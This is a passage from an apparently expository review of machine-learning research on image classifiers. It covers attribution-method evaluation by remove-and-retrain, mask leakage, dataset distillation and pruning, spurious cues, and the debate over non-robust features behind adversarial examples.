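The pattern of kept and removed pixels, called a mask, can also reveal the class. *Hide&Seek* (2026) describes how this happens when engineers train one network to select parts of the input and another to classify them, a problem that Neil Jethani and colleagues identified in 2021. With ten classes, the selecting network could keep only pixel 1 for the first class, only pixel 2 for the second, and so on. The classifier could then identify the class from the pixel's position and ignore its colour.

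A subtler case is when one input decides which other input matters. Suppose the correct rule is to use input A if the temperature is below zero and input B otherwise. The selecting network can drop the temperature and keep only A or B, because the choice between them shows whether the temperature was below zero. The temperature would then look irrelevant even though the rule depends on it.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separated the information in the pixels from the information in the mask. They used mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after the removed pixels have been filled in, then

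$$I(x';C)=\underbrace{I(C;x'\mid M)}_{\text{feature information}}+\underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask information}}-\underbrace{I(C;M\mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

The left side limits how accurate a network trained on the reduced images can be. Feature information is what the image adds for someone who already knows the mask, and mask information is what the mask reveals by itself. The mitigator is what the mask would still add for someone who has seen the reduced image, so it is large when the mask is well hidden and zero when it is plainly visible.

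In their example, a network must say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, and an experimenter blacks out the side that contains it. If both answers are equally common, the class carries one bit of information. The remaining pixels add nothing, the mask reveals the whole bit, and the mitigator is zero because the black area is visible, so the formula gives $0+1-0=1$. A retrained network can therefore be right every time although the object is gone. If the experimenter instead filled the gap so well that nobody could find it, the mitigator would be one bit and the total would be $0+1-1=0$.

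Rong and colleagues tested whether this happens with real images, using masks from eight attribution methods, which score each pixel's importance to a trained network's decision. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks alone, without pixel values. Its accuracy reached almost 80% with masks from the most revealing method, compared with 85% on full images. A small network could also identify almost perfectly which pixels had been filled with the dataset's average colour, so the mitigator was close to zero.

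Carter and colleagues' reduced images have the same weakness, because they set the removed pixels to a fixed value that a network can easily recognise. The positions of 51 pixels out of 1,024 could in principle carry almost 290 bits, while identifying one of ten classes takes only 3.3. But Rong and colleagues tested masks from attribution methods, and backward selection may leak much less through pixel positions. Carter and colleagues report no network trained on their masks alone, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. The experiment would only require replacing each kept pixel with white and training again.

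However, a low score on such a test would not be conclusive. In the example with red and blue pixels, the positions are random and the colours carry the code, so the formula would count the code as feature information. Measuring the whole effect of the selection would also require the comparison of individual mistakes.

### Removing the important pixels instead

Hooker and colleagues, whose random-pixel results showed why retraining matters, designed remove-and-retrain to judge attribution methods. The procedure is close to the reverse of Carter and colleagues' experiment. They use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every image by importance, replace the top 10%, 30% or up to 90% with the average colour in both training and test images, and train new networks from scratch. If the method has found the pixels that matter, accuracy should drop quickly as more are replaced.

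Hooker and colleagues found that removing the pixels that three common methods rated most important lowered accuracy less than removing the same number of random pixels. Removing the pixels chosen by SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy estimates, lowered accuracy much more than random removal did. Like Carter and colleagues, they also tested keeping the most important pixels and removing the rest. All the methods scored within a narrow range on this test, so high accuracy on kept pixels is a poor measure of how well a method chose them.

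As with the fire engine's colour and shape, accuracy may also hold up because other pixels contain the same information. Hooker and colleagues illustrated this with artificial data that had 16 inputs, of which four carried the same signal and 12 were irrelevant. They removed the inputs in the worst order, irrelevant ones first. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, which made the irrelevant inputs look important. With retraining, it held until they had removed all 12 irrelevant inputs, 75% of the total, and began removing the informative ones. But because those four were redundant, removing some of them might have had little effect. Such redundancy is common in photographs, and Rong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.89 between adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10.

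Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) make this argument precise in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*. Suppose two images differ in two pixels, and either difference is enough to tell them apart. Accuracy falls only once both pixels are gone, so the test cannot show which one a network relied on more. The result also depends on describing the image as pixels. In another description, the same difference could be a single number, such as the strength of one striped pattern, and removing that number would be enough to lower accuracy. Their alternative shifts each image away from the direction that an attribution method identifies, then uses an image generator to make the shifted image look natural again.

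### Hiding the mask

Rong and colleagues fill each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours to stop the mask from leaking the class. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves for all of them together. It also adds a little noise so that a network cannot recognise the averages.

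The new filling changed how the methods ranked. With a fixed fill colour, a smoothed version of integrated gradients ranked last of four when the researchers started by removing the most important pixels, but first when they started with the least important. With the new filling, it ranked first in both tests. This was the method whose masks alone had given almost 80% accuracy. Leakage may therefore explain part of Hooker and colleagues' negative results, because a revealing mask keeps accuracy high after the important pixels have been removed.

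When the removed parts of an image were filled in better, retraining also changed the ranking of methods much less. Rong and colleagues therefore proposed skipping retraining, which cut computing time by about 99%.

Convolutional networks can react to a visible mask even if they were never trained on one. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 began to classify many of the images as mazes, crossword puzzles or cartons, apparently because of the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of the image was missing, the network's new answers were mostly unrelated to the content. Retraining with random patches blacked out largely solved this. A simpler solution is to use a vision transformer, which can process an image with some patches left out and nothing put in their place. When Jain and colleagues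 did this, the transformer usually kept its original answer, and its wrong answers were still related to the right one.

Removals of the same size are not always comparable, even when the mask is hidden. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2026) removed either random scattered pixels or a single random rectangle from bird photographs and retrained a ResNet-50 each time.

| Share of the image removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
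|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The percentage of pixels removed is a poor measure of how much information is lost, because neighbouring pixels can substitute for scattered missing pixels but not for a missing head or wing.

An attribution method can score better on remove-and-retrain tests simply by removing pixels in larger patches. Song and colleagues produced such patches by blurring the importance scores before choosing which pixels to remove. Blurring uses only the scores, so it cannot add information about what the network relies on, yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons that used Rong and colleagues' correction, which hides the mask, so hiding the mask does not remove the bias toward larger patches.

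A small example from the same paper shows that a method can score well without accurately describing the network. Each image has two independent pixels, and the label is the value of the first. Some networks use the second pixel. One method correctly identifies the pixel each network uses, while another always names the first, regardless of the network. The method that always names the first pixel scores better, because removing that pixel always destroys the information about the label. Remove-and-retrain measures how useful the removed pixels are for the task, but a particular network may rely on something else.

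### Making images simpler

Blanking pixels is a crude way to remove information, because each pixel either stays or goes. Schirrmeister, Hooker and colleagues (2022), in *When Less Is More*, developed a method called SimpleBits that can blur, fade or flatten any part of an image. It measures an image's complexity by how many bits an efficient code would need to store it. A generative model $G$, trained on many small photographs, assigns each image a probability $p_G(x)$, and the number of bits per dimension is

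$$\text{bpd}(x)=-\frac{\log_2 p_G(x)}{d}$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and takes 3,072 bytes to store uncompressed, at 8 bits per value. At 1 bit per dimension it would take 384 bytes. Smooth, plain images get low values and cluttered ones get high values.

SimpleBits trains a second network, the simplifier, alongside the classifier. For each batch of images $X$, the simplifier produces simpler versions $\tilde X$, and the classifier takes one training step on them, which changes its weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. The simplifier then learns to reduce

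$$L=-\lambda\log p_G(\tilde X)+\ell(X;\theta')+\ell(\tilde X;\theta)+\ell(\tilde X;\theta')$$

The first term rewards simplicity, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The second measures how well the classifier performs on the original images after training on the simplified ones, using the same idea as back-propagating through training. The last two terms measure performance on the simplified images before and after the training step, and make training more stable.

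The second term also limits label leakage. If only accuracy on simplified images counted, the simplifier could turn every image of a class into the same picture, which would contain no information beyond the label. Training on such pictures should help little with real images. Some leakage is still possible because the last two terms reward images that make the class obvious.

### Planted distractors

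Schirrmeister and colleagues tested the method on images that contained irrelevant material they had added themselves:

- **A digit beside a piece of clothing, labelled by the digit.** The simplifier removed the clothing.
- **A digit covered in random noise.** The noise disappeared.
- **A digit blended with a CIFAR-10 photograph, labelled by the digit.** Most of the photograph disappeared, leaving faint traces of colour.
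- **A CIFAR-10 photograph with horizontal or vertical stripes, labelled by their direction.** Only the tips of the vertical stripes remained.

The first three results are good evidence that the method can find irrelevant content without anyone specifying it in advance. The stripes show a limit of the method, which can also remove content that predicts the label. With two classes, marking one is enough, because the absence of the mark identifies the other. The horizontal stripes predicted the label just as well as the vertical ones, but keeping both would have taken more bits. The simplified images therefore keep a way to tell the classes apart that needs few bits, but a classifier trained on the unsimplified images might use either kind of stripe or both.

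With ordinary datasets, nobody knows in advance which parts of an image are irrelevant. As Schirrmeister and colleagues varied $\lambda$ to make the images simpler, accuracy fell on all four datasets they tried, and more steeply on CIFAR-10 than on simpler datasets such as MNIST. Heavily simplified CIFAR-10 images kept some colours, such as the green of a frog or the blue sky behind a plane, and some of the texture of cats and frogs.

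### Simpler distilled images

Schirrmeister and colleagues also added the simplicity term to gradient matching, so that the optimiser made the synthetic images both few and simple:

$$\min_{\mathcal S}\; D\big(\nabla_\theta\ell(\mathcal T;\theta),\nabla_\theta\ell(\mathcal S;\theta)\big)-\lambda\sum_{s\in\mathcal S}\log p_G(s)$$

On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two other datasets, distilled images could be reduced to substantially fewer bits while networks trained on them mostly kept their accuracy. The images became visibly smoother, so much of the fine, high-frequency pattern in ordinary distilled images is unnecessary for training. Looking at a distilled image to work out what a network learns can therefore mislead, because some of the visible detail may be a by-product of the optimisation.

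The distilled images were also smoother than the individually simplified ones, which led Schirrmeister and colleagues to suggest that distillation already favours simple features. That would fit Yang and colleagues' account of early learning. However, small distilled sets give low accuracy on CIFAR-10, so accuracy has less room to fall than with the full dataset. The measure of simplicity also favours smooth images, so the smoothness is partly a result of the measure and is less informative than the finding that accuracy held up.

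In a further experiment, the researchers distilled a collection of chest X-rays to one image per class for each of two tasks: detecting pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and telling male from female patients. The images for the two classes looked almost the same, so the researchers overlaid them in different colours to bring out the differences. The image for pleural effusion had a larger white area at the bottom of the lung, where fluid shows up on an X-ray. The image for female patients had slightly smaller lungs. Radiologists already know about both differences.

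These results show that a distilled set can keep a medically meaningful sign without anyone specifying it. But Schirrmeister and colleagues knew which signs to look for, and it can be easy to match a faint difference between two images to a known sign. They did not test whether a model trained on the full dataset relies on the same signs. A hospital's X-rays may contain other clues, such as equipment that appears more often with sick patients, and a single smooth image per class might not show them.

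The researchers came closer to testing which features a classifier relies on when they applied SimpleBits to classifiers that had already finished training. This version shrinks the classifier's weights to imitate forgetting, then looks for the simplest image that would push the weights back in the same direction as the original image would. For six CIFAR-10 photographs that a classifier had mislabelled, the simplified images suggested possible causes, such as black dots, a treetop or an unusual colour. When the researchers edited the suspected feature out of each original photograph, the classifier labelled it correctly. They chose the six examples, so the experiment does not show how often the method finds the cause.

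## Do spurious cues and invisible features survive?

Reducing a dataset can strengthen, weaken or remove a spurious cue. If most images of a class share a colour or background, distillation tends to keep that cue and lose the few images that break the pattern. Pruning can remove a weak cue if it drops the examples that contain it, but it can also concentrate a strong one. Some reduced datasets contain patterns that people cannot see, and a network can learn to classify ordinary photographs from these patterns alone.

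### Planting a cue before distillation

Lu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Dataset Bias on Dataset Distillation*, gave each digit in MNIST its own colour and each class in CIFAR-10 its own kind of corruption, such as fog for birds and pixelation for ships. They varied the share of training images that had their class's cue and distilled each version to 50 images per class. They then tested networks on images where the cue did not indicate the correct class.

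| Training images with the cue | Colour: full data | Colour: gradient matching | Colour: distribution matching | Corruption: full data | Corruption: gradient matching | Corruption: distribution matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.5% | 97.3% | 97.4% | 73.8% | 41.7% | 52.3% |
| 50% | 99.3% | 93.8% | 94.0% | 67.1% | 36.8% | 47.5% |
| 80% | 98.5% | 86.9% | 74.2% | 55.0% | 29.7% | 42.1% |
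| 95% | 95.2% | 65.1% | 12.9% | 37.3% | 27.6% | 38.2% |
| 100% | 8.9% | 0.2% | 6.5% | 24.6% | 26.0% | 36.7% |

When 95% of the digits had their class's colour, the full-data model still scored 95.2%. The other 5% come to about 3,000 digits, enough for the network to learn shape. Distribution matching lost nearly all of the information those digits provided.

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Bias in Dataset Distillation*, found the same pattern with 10 images per class. When 95% of the digits had a colour cue, accuracy fell by 4 points for the model trained on the full data and by more than 50 points for networks trained on distilled digits. The researchers suggest two reasons: networks learn colour easily, so an optimiser gains a lot by encoding it, and a small set has little room for exceptions. Ten randomly chosen digits have a 60% chance of including no exceptions.

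Their results for random real images, again with the cue on 95% of the digits, suggest that small size does much of the damage.

| Training set | 10 images per class | 50 images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Random real digits | 17.4% | 27.2% |
| Distribution matching | 19.6% | 23.8% |
| Gradient matching | 27.3% | 68.5% |
| Trajectory matching | 47.7% | 33.9% |

At 10 images per class, every distilled set gave better accuracy than random digits. Distillation amplified the cue compared with the full dataset, but not compared with a random subset of the same size.

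Gradient matching gives more weight to examples with larger errors, which may explain why it did so much better than distribution matching at 50 images per class. Suppose 95% of zeros are red, and a network that mostly follows colour gives the correct class a probability of 90% for red zeros and 10% for the rest. The errors are then 0.1 and 0.9, and the zeros that are not red contribute

$$\frac{0.05\times0.9}{0.05\times0.9+0.95\times0.1}\approx 32\%$$

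of the total error, although they make up only 5% of the class average that distribution matching copies.

Corruption cues, by contrast, became weaker after distillation. When every training image carried the cue, networks trained on distribution-matched images beat the full-data model by 12 points. Cui and colleagues saw a similar effect and suggest that distilled images blend many photographs, which blurs the distilled images and cancels out noise. Blending would explain the loss of fine patterns such as pixelation, but not the whole result. Lu and colleagues' corruptions also included fog, higher brightness and stronger colour saturation, which an average of many images would keep. Testing each corruption separately would show which ones fade.

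### Groups of unequal size

The averaging that favours common colours can also favour the larger of two groups of people. Zhou, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *FairDD*, and Moslemi, Hosseini Dashtbayaz and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment*, trace this to the matching objective. Suppose a class contains groups $a$ and $b$, which make up shares $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$ of its images and have average features $\Phi_a$ and $\Phi_b$. Distribution matching moves the average of the synthetic images towards

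$$\Phi_S=\pi_a\Phi_a+\pi_b\Phi_b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \|\Phi_a-\Phi_S\|=\pi_b\,\|\Phi_a-\Phi_b\|$$

If group $a$ makes up 10% of the class, the synthetic average is nine times as far from $a$ as from $b$. The mismatch depends on the imbalance and the distance between the groups, and it disappears if the groups have the same average features.

Moslemi and colleagues measured unfairness as the largest accuracy gap between two groups within any one class. The table shows this gap in percentage points for networks trained on the full data and on sets distilled by distribution matching. In the greyscale version of CIFAR-10, the cue is whether an image is in colour. UTKFace and BFFHQ contain photographs of faces.

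| Dataset | Full data | 10 images per class | 100 images per class | 100 per class, groups weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST with coloured digits | 10.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, part greyscale | 49.0 | 56.3 | 82.9 | 9.4 |
| UTKFace | 43.6 | 54.2 | 48.8 | 32.3 |
| BFFHQ | 64.0 | 44.8 | 63.5 | 7.9 |

Distillation widened the gap on the first three datasets but not on BFFHQ, possibly because accuracy there was low. A network that only guessed would have no gap, and at 10 images per class the BFFHQ network was right 65% of the time on a two-class task. With IDC, the improved form of gradient matching, the BFFHQ gap fell to 7.1 points at 100 images per class, but accuracy was only 51%.

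Moslemi and colleagues also say that smaller distilled sets amplify bias more. In this table, only the UTKFace figures fit that claim. On the greyscale version of CIFAR-10, the gap grew with the size of the distilled set.

Their controlled experiments more clearly support the account of imbalance and distance. They varied the size of the majority group in CIFAR-10 while keeping the difference between the groups fixed. As the majority grew from 60% to 85%, the gap rose from 14 to 53 points with full data and from 27 to 79 points with distribution matching. When the majority was 80% but the two groups were identical, the gap was zero for every method.

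The remedy is to give each group equal weight in the average. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on coloured digits with 10 images per class, this raised accuracy from 25.0% to 94.6%. Moslemi and colleagues first average the groups and then match that average, while Zhou and colleagues match all the groups at once. With squared distances, both objectives have the same optimum, the plain average of the group averages. But on the greyscale version of CIFAR-10, Moslemi and colleagues report a gap of 9.4 points for their method and 25.2 for Zhou and colleagues', so something other than the optimum must explain the difference.

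Both methods need to know which group each image belongs to. Cui and colleagues avoid this requirement by giving less weight to images that have many close neighbours in a feature space trained to pick up the cue. With 50 coloured digits per class, accuracy rose from 23.8% to 91.5%. Correcting the bias after distillation reached only 53.7%, because the distilled set no longer contained any digits in unusual colours.

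### Pruning the examples that teach a cue

Pruning keeps real images, so a researcher can count how many carry a cue, but this count is a poor guide to whether a network will rely on the cue. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10 and ranked the images of one class by the error norm described earlier. They drew a line through the middle of 100 of these images, 2% of the class, and trained a new network. To measure its reliance on the line, they added the same line to every test image of another class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class.

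The network misclassified almost all of these test images when the line was in the 100 hardest training images, and almost none when it was in the 100 easiest. This is probably because the network can already classify easy images by their content, so the line lowers the loss very little.

Mulchandani and Kim repeated the test on text, using a language model that classifies whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. They added "never" to the end of 100 of the 57,498 contradictions in the training data, then measured accuracy on test examples from the other two classes that also ended in "never".

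| Where "never" appeared in training | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 67.4% |
| 100 easiest contradictions | 55.2% |
| 100 hardest contradictions | 1.0% |

Easy examples had some effect here, but a far smaller one than hard examples.

When only easy images had the line, the network relied on it for roughly the first half of training and then mostly stopped. Most distillation methods draw on early training, so they might preserve a cue that the full-data model would later stop using. That could be another reason colours and backgrounds grow stronger in distilled sets.

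Mulchandani and Kim tested whether removing a few examples would stop a network from relying on a spurious cue. They trained a network to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities, using a training set in which only men wore glasses. Removing the hardest tenth of the photographs with glasses substantially improved accuracy on women with glasses, but removing the easiest 97% of those photographs did not help. Mulchandani and Kim report that the hardest tenth made up 1% of the training set, although the counts in their appendix imply 2.5%.

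If nobody knows which images contain the cue, which images to drop depends on how strong the cue is. A weak cue barely changes how hard an image is, so images that contain it are spread evenly across the difficulty range. Dropping the hardest images of each class then removes the ones from which the network learns the cue, and this worked for the glasses. A strong cue makes the images that contain it easy, so the hardest images are mostly those without it. Dropping them would make the cue even more reliable in the remaining training set.

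Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for when this happens. They use a simplified mathematical model of very wide networks, in which a share $\alpha$ of the images have a cue that agrees with the label. The cue has strength $\beta^s$ and the real content has strength $\beta^c$. If

$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c$$

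then, early in training, the expected loss is below $\ln 2$ for every image where the cue agrees with the label and above $\ln 2$ for every other image. A loss of $\ln 2$ is what a 50–50 guess between two classes would give. Scores based on loss therefore sort the images by the cue, however easy or hard the real content is. When 95% of images have the cue, it needs to be only slightly stronger than the content to meet the condition. At 60%, it must be more than five times as strong.

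This complicates the usual advice on pruning, because methods that keep hard examples will keep the ones that teach a weak cue, while methods that keep easy examples will favour images with a strong cue. These effects may contribute to the bias that Vysogorets and colleagues found in networks trained on pruned data.

Fazla and Hashemi train one network to learn mainly the cue and a second to learn what the first misses, so each image gets separate scores for its cue and its content. When a cue is strong, Mulchandani and Kim instead use group labels and drop the hardest of the examples that contain it. On the sentence task, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 65.9% to 75.9%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.1%. An older method that gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss reached 77.7% on the worst group without dropping any examples.

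Examples that contain a spurious cue need to be removed before training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tested removing them afterwards, by training finished networks for another 70 epochs on the remaining images. On all three datasets, the networks relied on the cue about as much as before.

### Training sets with only robust or non-robust features

Some patterns that networks use are too faint for a person to notice, unlike a colour or a pair of glasses. Researchers know about them mainly from adversarial examples, which are images changed very slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that these changes work because they alter faint patterns that really predict the class.

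They define a feature as a function $f(x)$ that gives a number for each image. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

For example, a faint striped pattern might have strength 0.1 in cats and −0.1 in dogs. It is useful, but it is a non-robust feature if an allowed change can shift its strength by 0.2, because an attacker can then turn the cat value into the dog value.

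Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that kept mainly robust features, using a network already trained to resist adversarial changes. For each training image $x$, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels to minimise

$$\min_{x_r}\;\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|$$

where $g$ gives the features in the network's second-to-last layer. They labelled the result $x_r$ with the class of $x$. The starting image had no connection to that class, so whatever remained of it could not help to predict the label.

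A new network trained in the ordinary way on these images was accurate on normal CIFAR-10 test images and kept a good part of that accuracy under attack. When Ilyas and colleagues built the images with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate on normal images but had almost no resistance to attack. Both new networks were trained the same way, so the difference came from the data.

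They built another dataset in which only non-robust features should have helped. For each photograph, they chose a different label $t$, made a tiny change that caused an ordinary network to classify the photograph as $t$, and stored the altered photograph with that label. To a person, a dog labelled as a cat in this set still looks like a dog. In one version the new labels were random, and in the other every class received a fixed wrong label, so all dogs might be labelled as cats.

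| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

These are accuracies on ordinary test images with correct labels. The last row is the most striking because a network that had learned what the photographs visibly show would label every test image of a dog as a cat and score close to zero.

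### Disputes over the hidden features

Goh (2019) suggested in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the tiny changes might also contain faint traces of visible features, and found that these traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy.

A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Let its weights be $w$, scaled to length 1. The most effective small change towards a label $t=\pm1$ is then $\varepsilon t w$, where $\varepsilon$ is its size. If $t$ is random, the original image is unrelated to it, so

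$$\mathbb{E}\big[t\,(x+\varepsilon t w)\big]=\varepsilon w$$

A new classifier that learns this average copies all the old classifier's weights, including those for visible features. With fixed wrong labels, $t=-y$ and the average becomes $\varepsilon w-\mathbb{E}[y\,x]$, where the subtracted term makes visible features count towards the wrong class. Leakage is therefore a serious objection to the result with random labels, but a much weaker one to the result with fixed wrong labels.

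The formula also shows that the altered images carry information from a network trained on the full dataset, much as a teacher's soft labels do. They are therefore not evidence that a small amount of data is enough. But the patterns the new network learned also had to work on unaltered photographs, so they must occur there too.

Goh also pointed out that a feature can be both useful and non-robust without containing any hidden information about the class. Suppose a network adds its measure of a cat's ears to a fragile pattern that has nothing to do with cats. The sum predicts the class, but a small change to the fragile pattern can reverse the prediction. Ilyas and colleagues reply that if the features were like this, a network trained on altered images would learn only the useless pattern and fail on real photographs, but it did not fail.

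Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but not others, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, and say that their argument needs only some adversarial examples to come from useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls those that don't "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. The experiments therefore support the claim that useful non-robust features exist, but the title of Ilyas and colleagues' 2019 paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, goes too far if it means that every adversarial example depends on them.

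### Can distilled images pass on resistance to attack?

*Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (2022) tested whether distillation discards fragile detail and so passes on resistance to attack, as the robust training set did. With Nguyen and colleagues' ridge-regression method, accuracy under attack was close to zero, as with the original datasets. On the sets of 50 images per class that Nguyen and colleagues had released, it was 0% in every case, even against a simple attack that takes a single step along the gradient.

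This is unsurprising, because ordinary distillation rewards accuracy on unaltered images, and non-robust features improve that accuracy. The paper therefore changed the objective to reward accuracy under attack as well. Ilyas and colleagues' robust images also got their resistance to attack from an already robust network. Shrinking a dataset does not by itself remove the features that attackers exploit.

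### What a person can miss in a reduced set

Someone checking Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled photographs would probably discard them as mislabelled, but a network trained on them can learn to classify real images. Counting the lines in Mulchandani and Kim's images would give 100 for each training set and no reason to expect opposite results.

When every original digit had its class's colour, each class in Lu and colleagues' distilled digits also had a single colour; when none did, each class had mixed colours. A single colour per class is a good reason to suspect that a network trained on the distilled digits will classify by colour, but confirming this requires testing it on digits in the wrong colours. For patterns too faint to see, the corresponding test is an adversarial attack.

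## Do distilled images show what a pre-trained model represents?

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper wrote that dataset distillation probably had interesting connections with interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, but that he did not yet know what they were. A reader replied that a distilled set could serve as an explanation of a whole training set and might expose spurious cues in it. Researchers have since distilled datasets using backbones, pre-trained networks that turn images into features. The distilled images look very different from one backbone to another, and some match a known weakness of the backbone. But the optimiser's settings account for much of how the images look, and ordinary tests also reveal the best-known weakness.

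### Linear gradient matching

In *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models*, George Cazenavette, Antonio Torralba and Vincent Sitzmann distil a dataset to one image per class for a fixed backbone. Only a linear classifier on top of it learns from the images. This classifier is a linear probe, used here to classify images rather than to find out what a network encodes.

They used four backbones: CLIP, MoCo-v3, DINO-v2 (the predecessor of DINOv3) and EVA-02, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of images. All four are vision transformers of about the same size, so differences between their distilled images should come mainly from how they were trained.

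Let $W$ be the weights of the linear classifier. The method compares the gradients that the real images $\mathcal{T}$ and the synthetic images $\mathcal{S}$ produce for these weights alone:

$$\min_{\mathcal{S}}\;1-\cos\big(\nabla_W\,\ell(\mathcal{T};W),\;\nabla_W\,\ell(\mathcal{S};W)\big)$$

One update goes as follows:

1. Draw a new classifier $W$ with random weights.
2. Make several copies of each synthetic image, each with its own random crop, flip and noise, and take an equal number of real images.
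3. Pass both batches through the backbone and the classifier, and compute the gradient of each batch's loss with respect to $W$.
4. Compute the loss above from the two gradients.
5. Work backwards through the classifier and the backbone to find how each synthetic pixel affects this loss, and adjust the pixels to lower it.

The algorithm repeats this 5,000 times. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting probes on ImageNet-1k.

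| Training images | CLIP | DINO-v2 | EVA-02 | MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random photograph per class | 31.7% | 50.3% | 37.7% | 38.8% |
| The photograph nearest each class's average features | 53.9% | 69.5% | 58.1% | 57.4% |
| One distilled image per class | 63.0% | 75.0% | 70.3% | 63.2% |
| All 1.3 million photographs | 78.7% | 83.0% | 81.7% | 76.5% |

Most of this accuracy comes from the backbone. With DINO-v2, one random photograph per class is enough to reach 50.3% accuracy, far more than a ResNet-18 trained from scratch reached on ten drifted images per class. The distilled image only has to indicate where its class lies among features that the backbone already computes.

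### What the images have to match

Xia, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Models via Statistical Flow Matching*, worked out what this objective asks of an image. A classifier with small random weights gives each of the $C$ classes a probability of about $1/C$, so the gradient for class $c$, which is the prediction error times the features, reduces to

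$$\nabla_{W_c}\ell\approx\frac{C-1}{C^2}\big(\bar\phi_{\text{other}}-\bar\phi_c\big)$$

where $\bar\phi_c$ is the average feature vector of the class and $\bar\phi_{\text{other}}$ that of all the other classes. This is the link between matching gradients and matching means that holds for freshly initialised networks. Here it holds throughout, because the algorithm draws a new classifier at every step.

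When Xia and colleagues replaced the random classifier with this formula, average accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset, changed by less than one point for every backbone. They then computed the class averages once, over the whole dataset, and matched the differences between them directly. A DINO-v2 probe trained on the resulting images reached 75.1% on ImageNet-1k, almost exactly the same as with linear gradient matching.

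A distilled image of this kind therefore mainly shows how the average features of its class differ from those of the other classes. It shows little about how much the photographs in the class vary, and rare kinds of photograph hardly affect it.

Distilled images are also atypical of their class. Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann plotted image features for ten kinds of fruit in two dimensions and found that the distilled images usually lay at the edge of their class's cluster or outside it. The loss depends on the direction of the difference between classes and does not penalize exaggerating that difference. Exaggeration seems to help most when classes are similar. Averaged over the four backbones, distilled images beat the photographs nearest the class averages by 8 points on ImageNet-1k and by 12 points on Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds.

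Distilled images depend on the dataset as much as on the backbone. When the researchers distilled a collection of paintings using DINO-v1, an earlier backbone trained only on ImageNet, they got distinct images for ten art styles. For Realism, Renaissance and Romanticism, the distilled image was colourful but the nearest real work in DINO-v1's feature space was black and white, so the method had not simply copied a painting. The distinct images suggest that DINO-v1's features can separate styles absent from its training data, although a probe's accuracy on new paintings would be better evidence.

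### Dogs and their backgrounds

The best-known argument that distilled images show a backbone's weakness uses Spawrious, a dataset of four dog breeds with misleading backgrounds. In the training images, bulldogs appear in forests, corgis in deserts, dachshunds on mountains and labradors in snow. The test images rearrange these pairs, such as by placing bulldogs on mountains and corgis in forests.

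A DINO-v2 probe trained on all the training data scored 78.1% on the test images, while a MoCo-v3 probe scored 35.8%. The distilled images seemed to explain the difference. Those made with DINO-v2 showed abstract but recognisable dogs of the right breeds, while in those made with MoCo-v3 only the backgrounds were clear. Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann concluded that MoCo-v3 seems to focus on the backgrounds instead of the dogs.

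The missing dogs in MoCo-v3's distilled Spawrious images are not evidence that the backbone fails to represent dogs. Every test image had a background that was paired with a different breed during training, so a probe that followed only the background would score 0%. The MoCo-v3 probe got more than a third of the images right. MoCo-v3's features also contain plenty of information about breeds, since a probe trained on all of Stanford Dogs told the 120 breeds apart with 72.3% accuracy.

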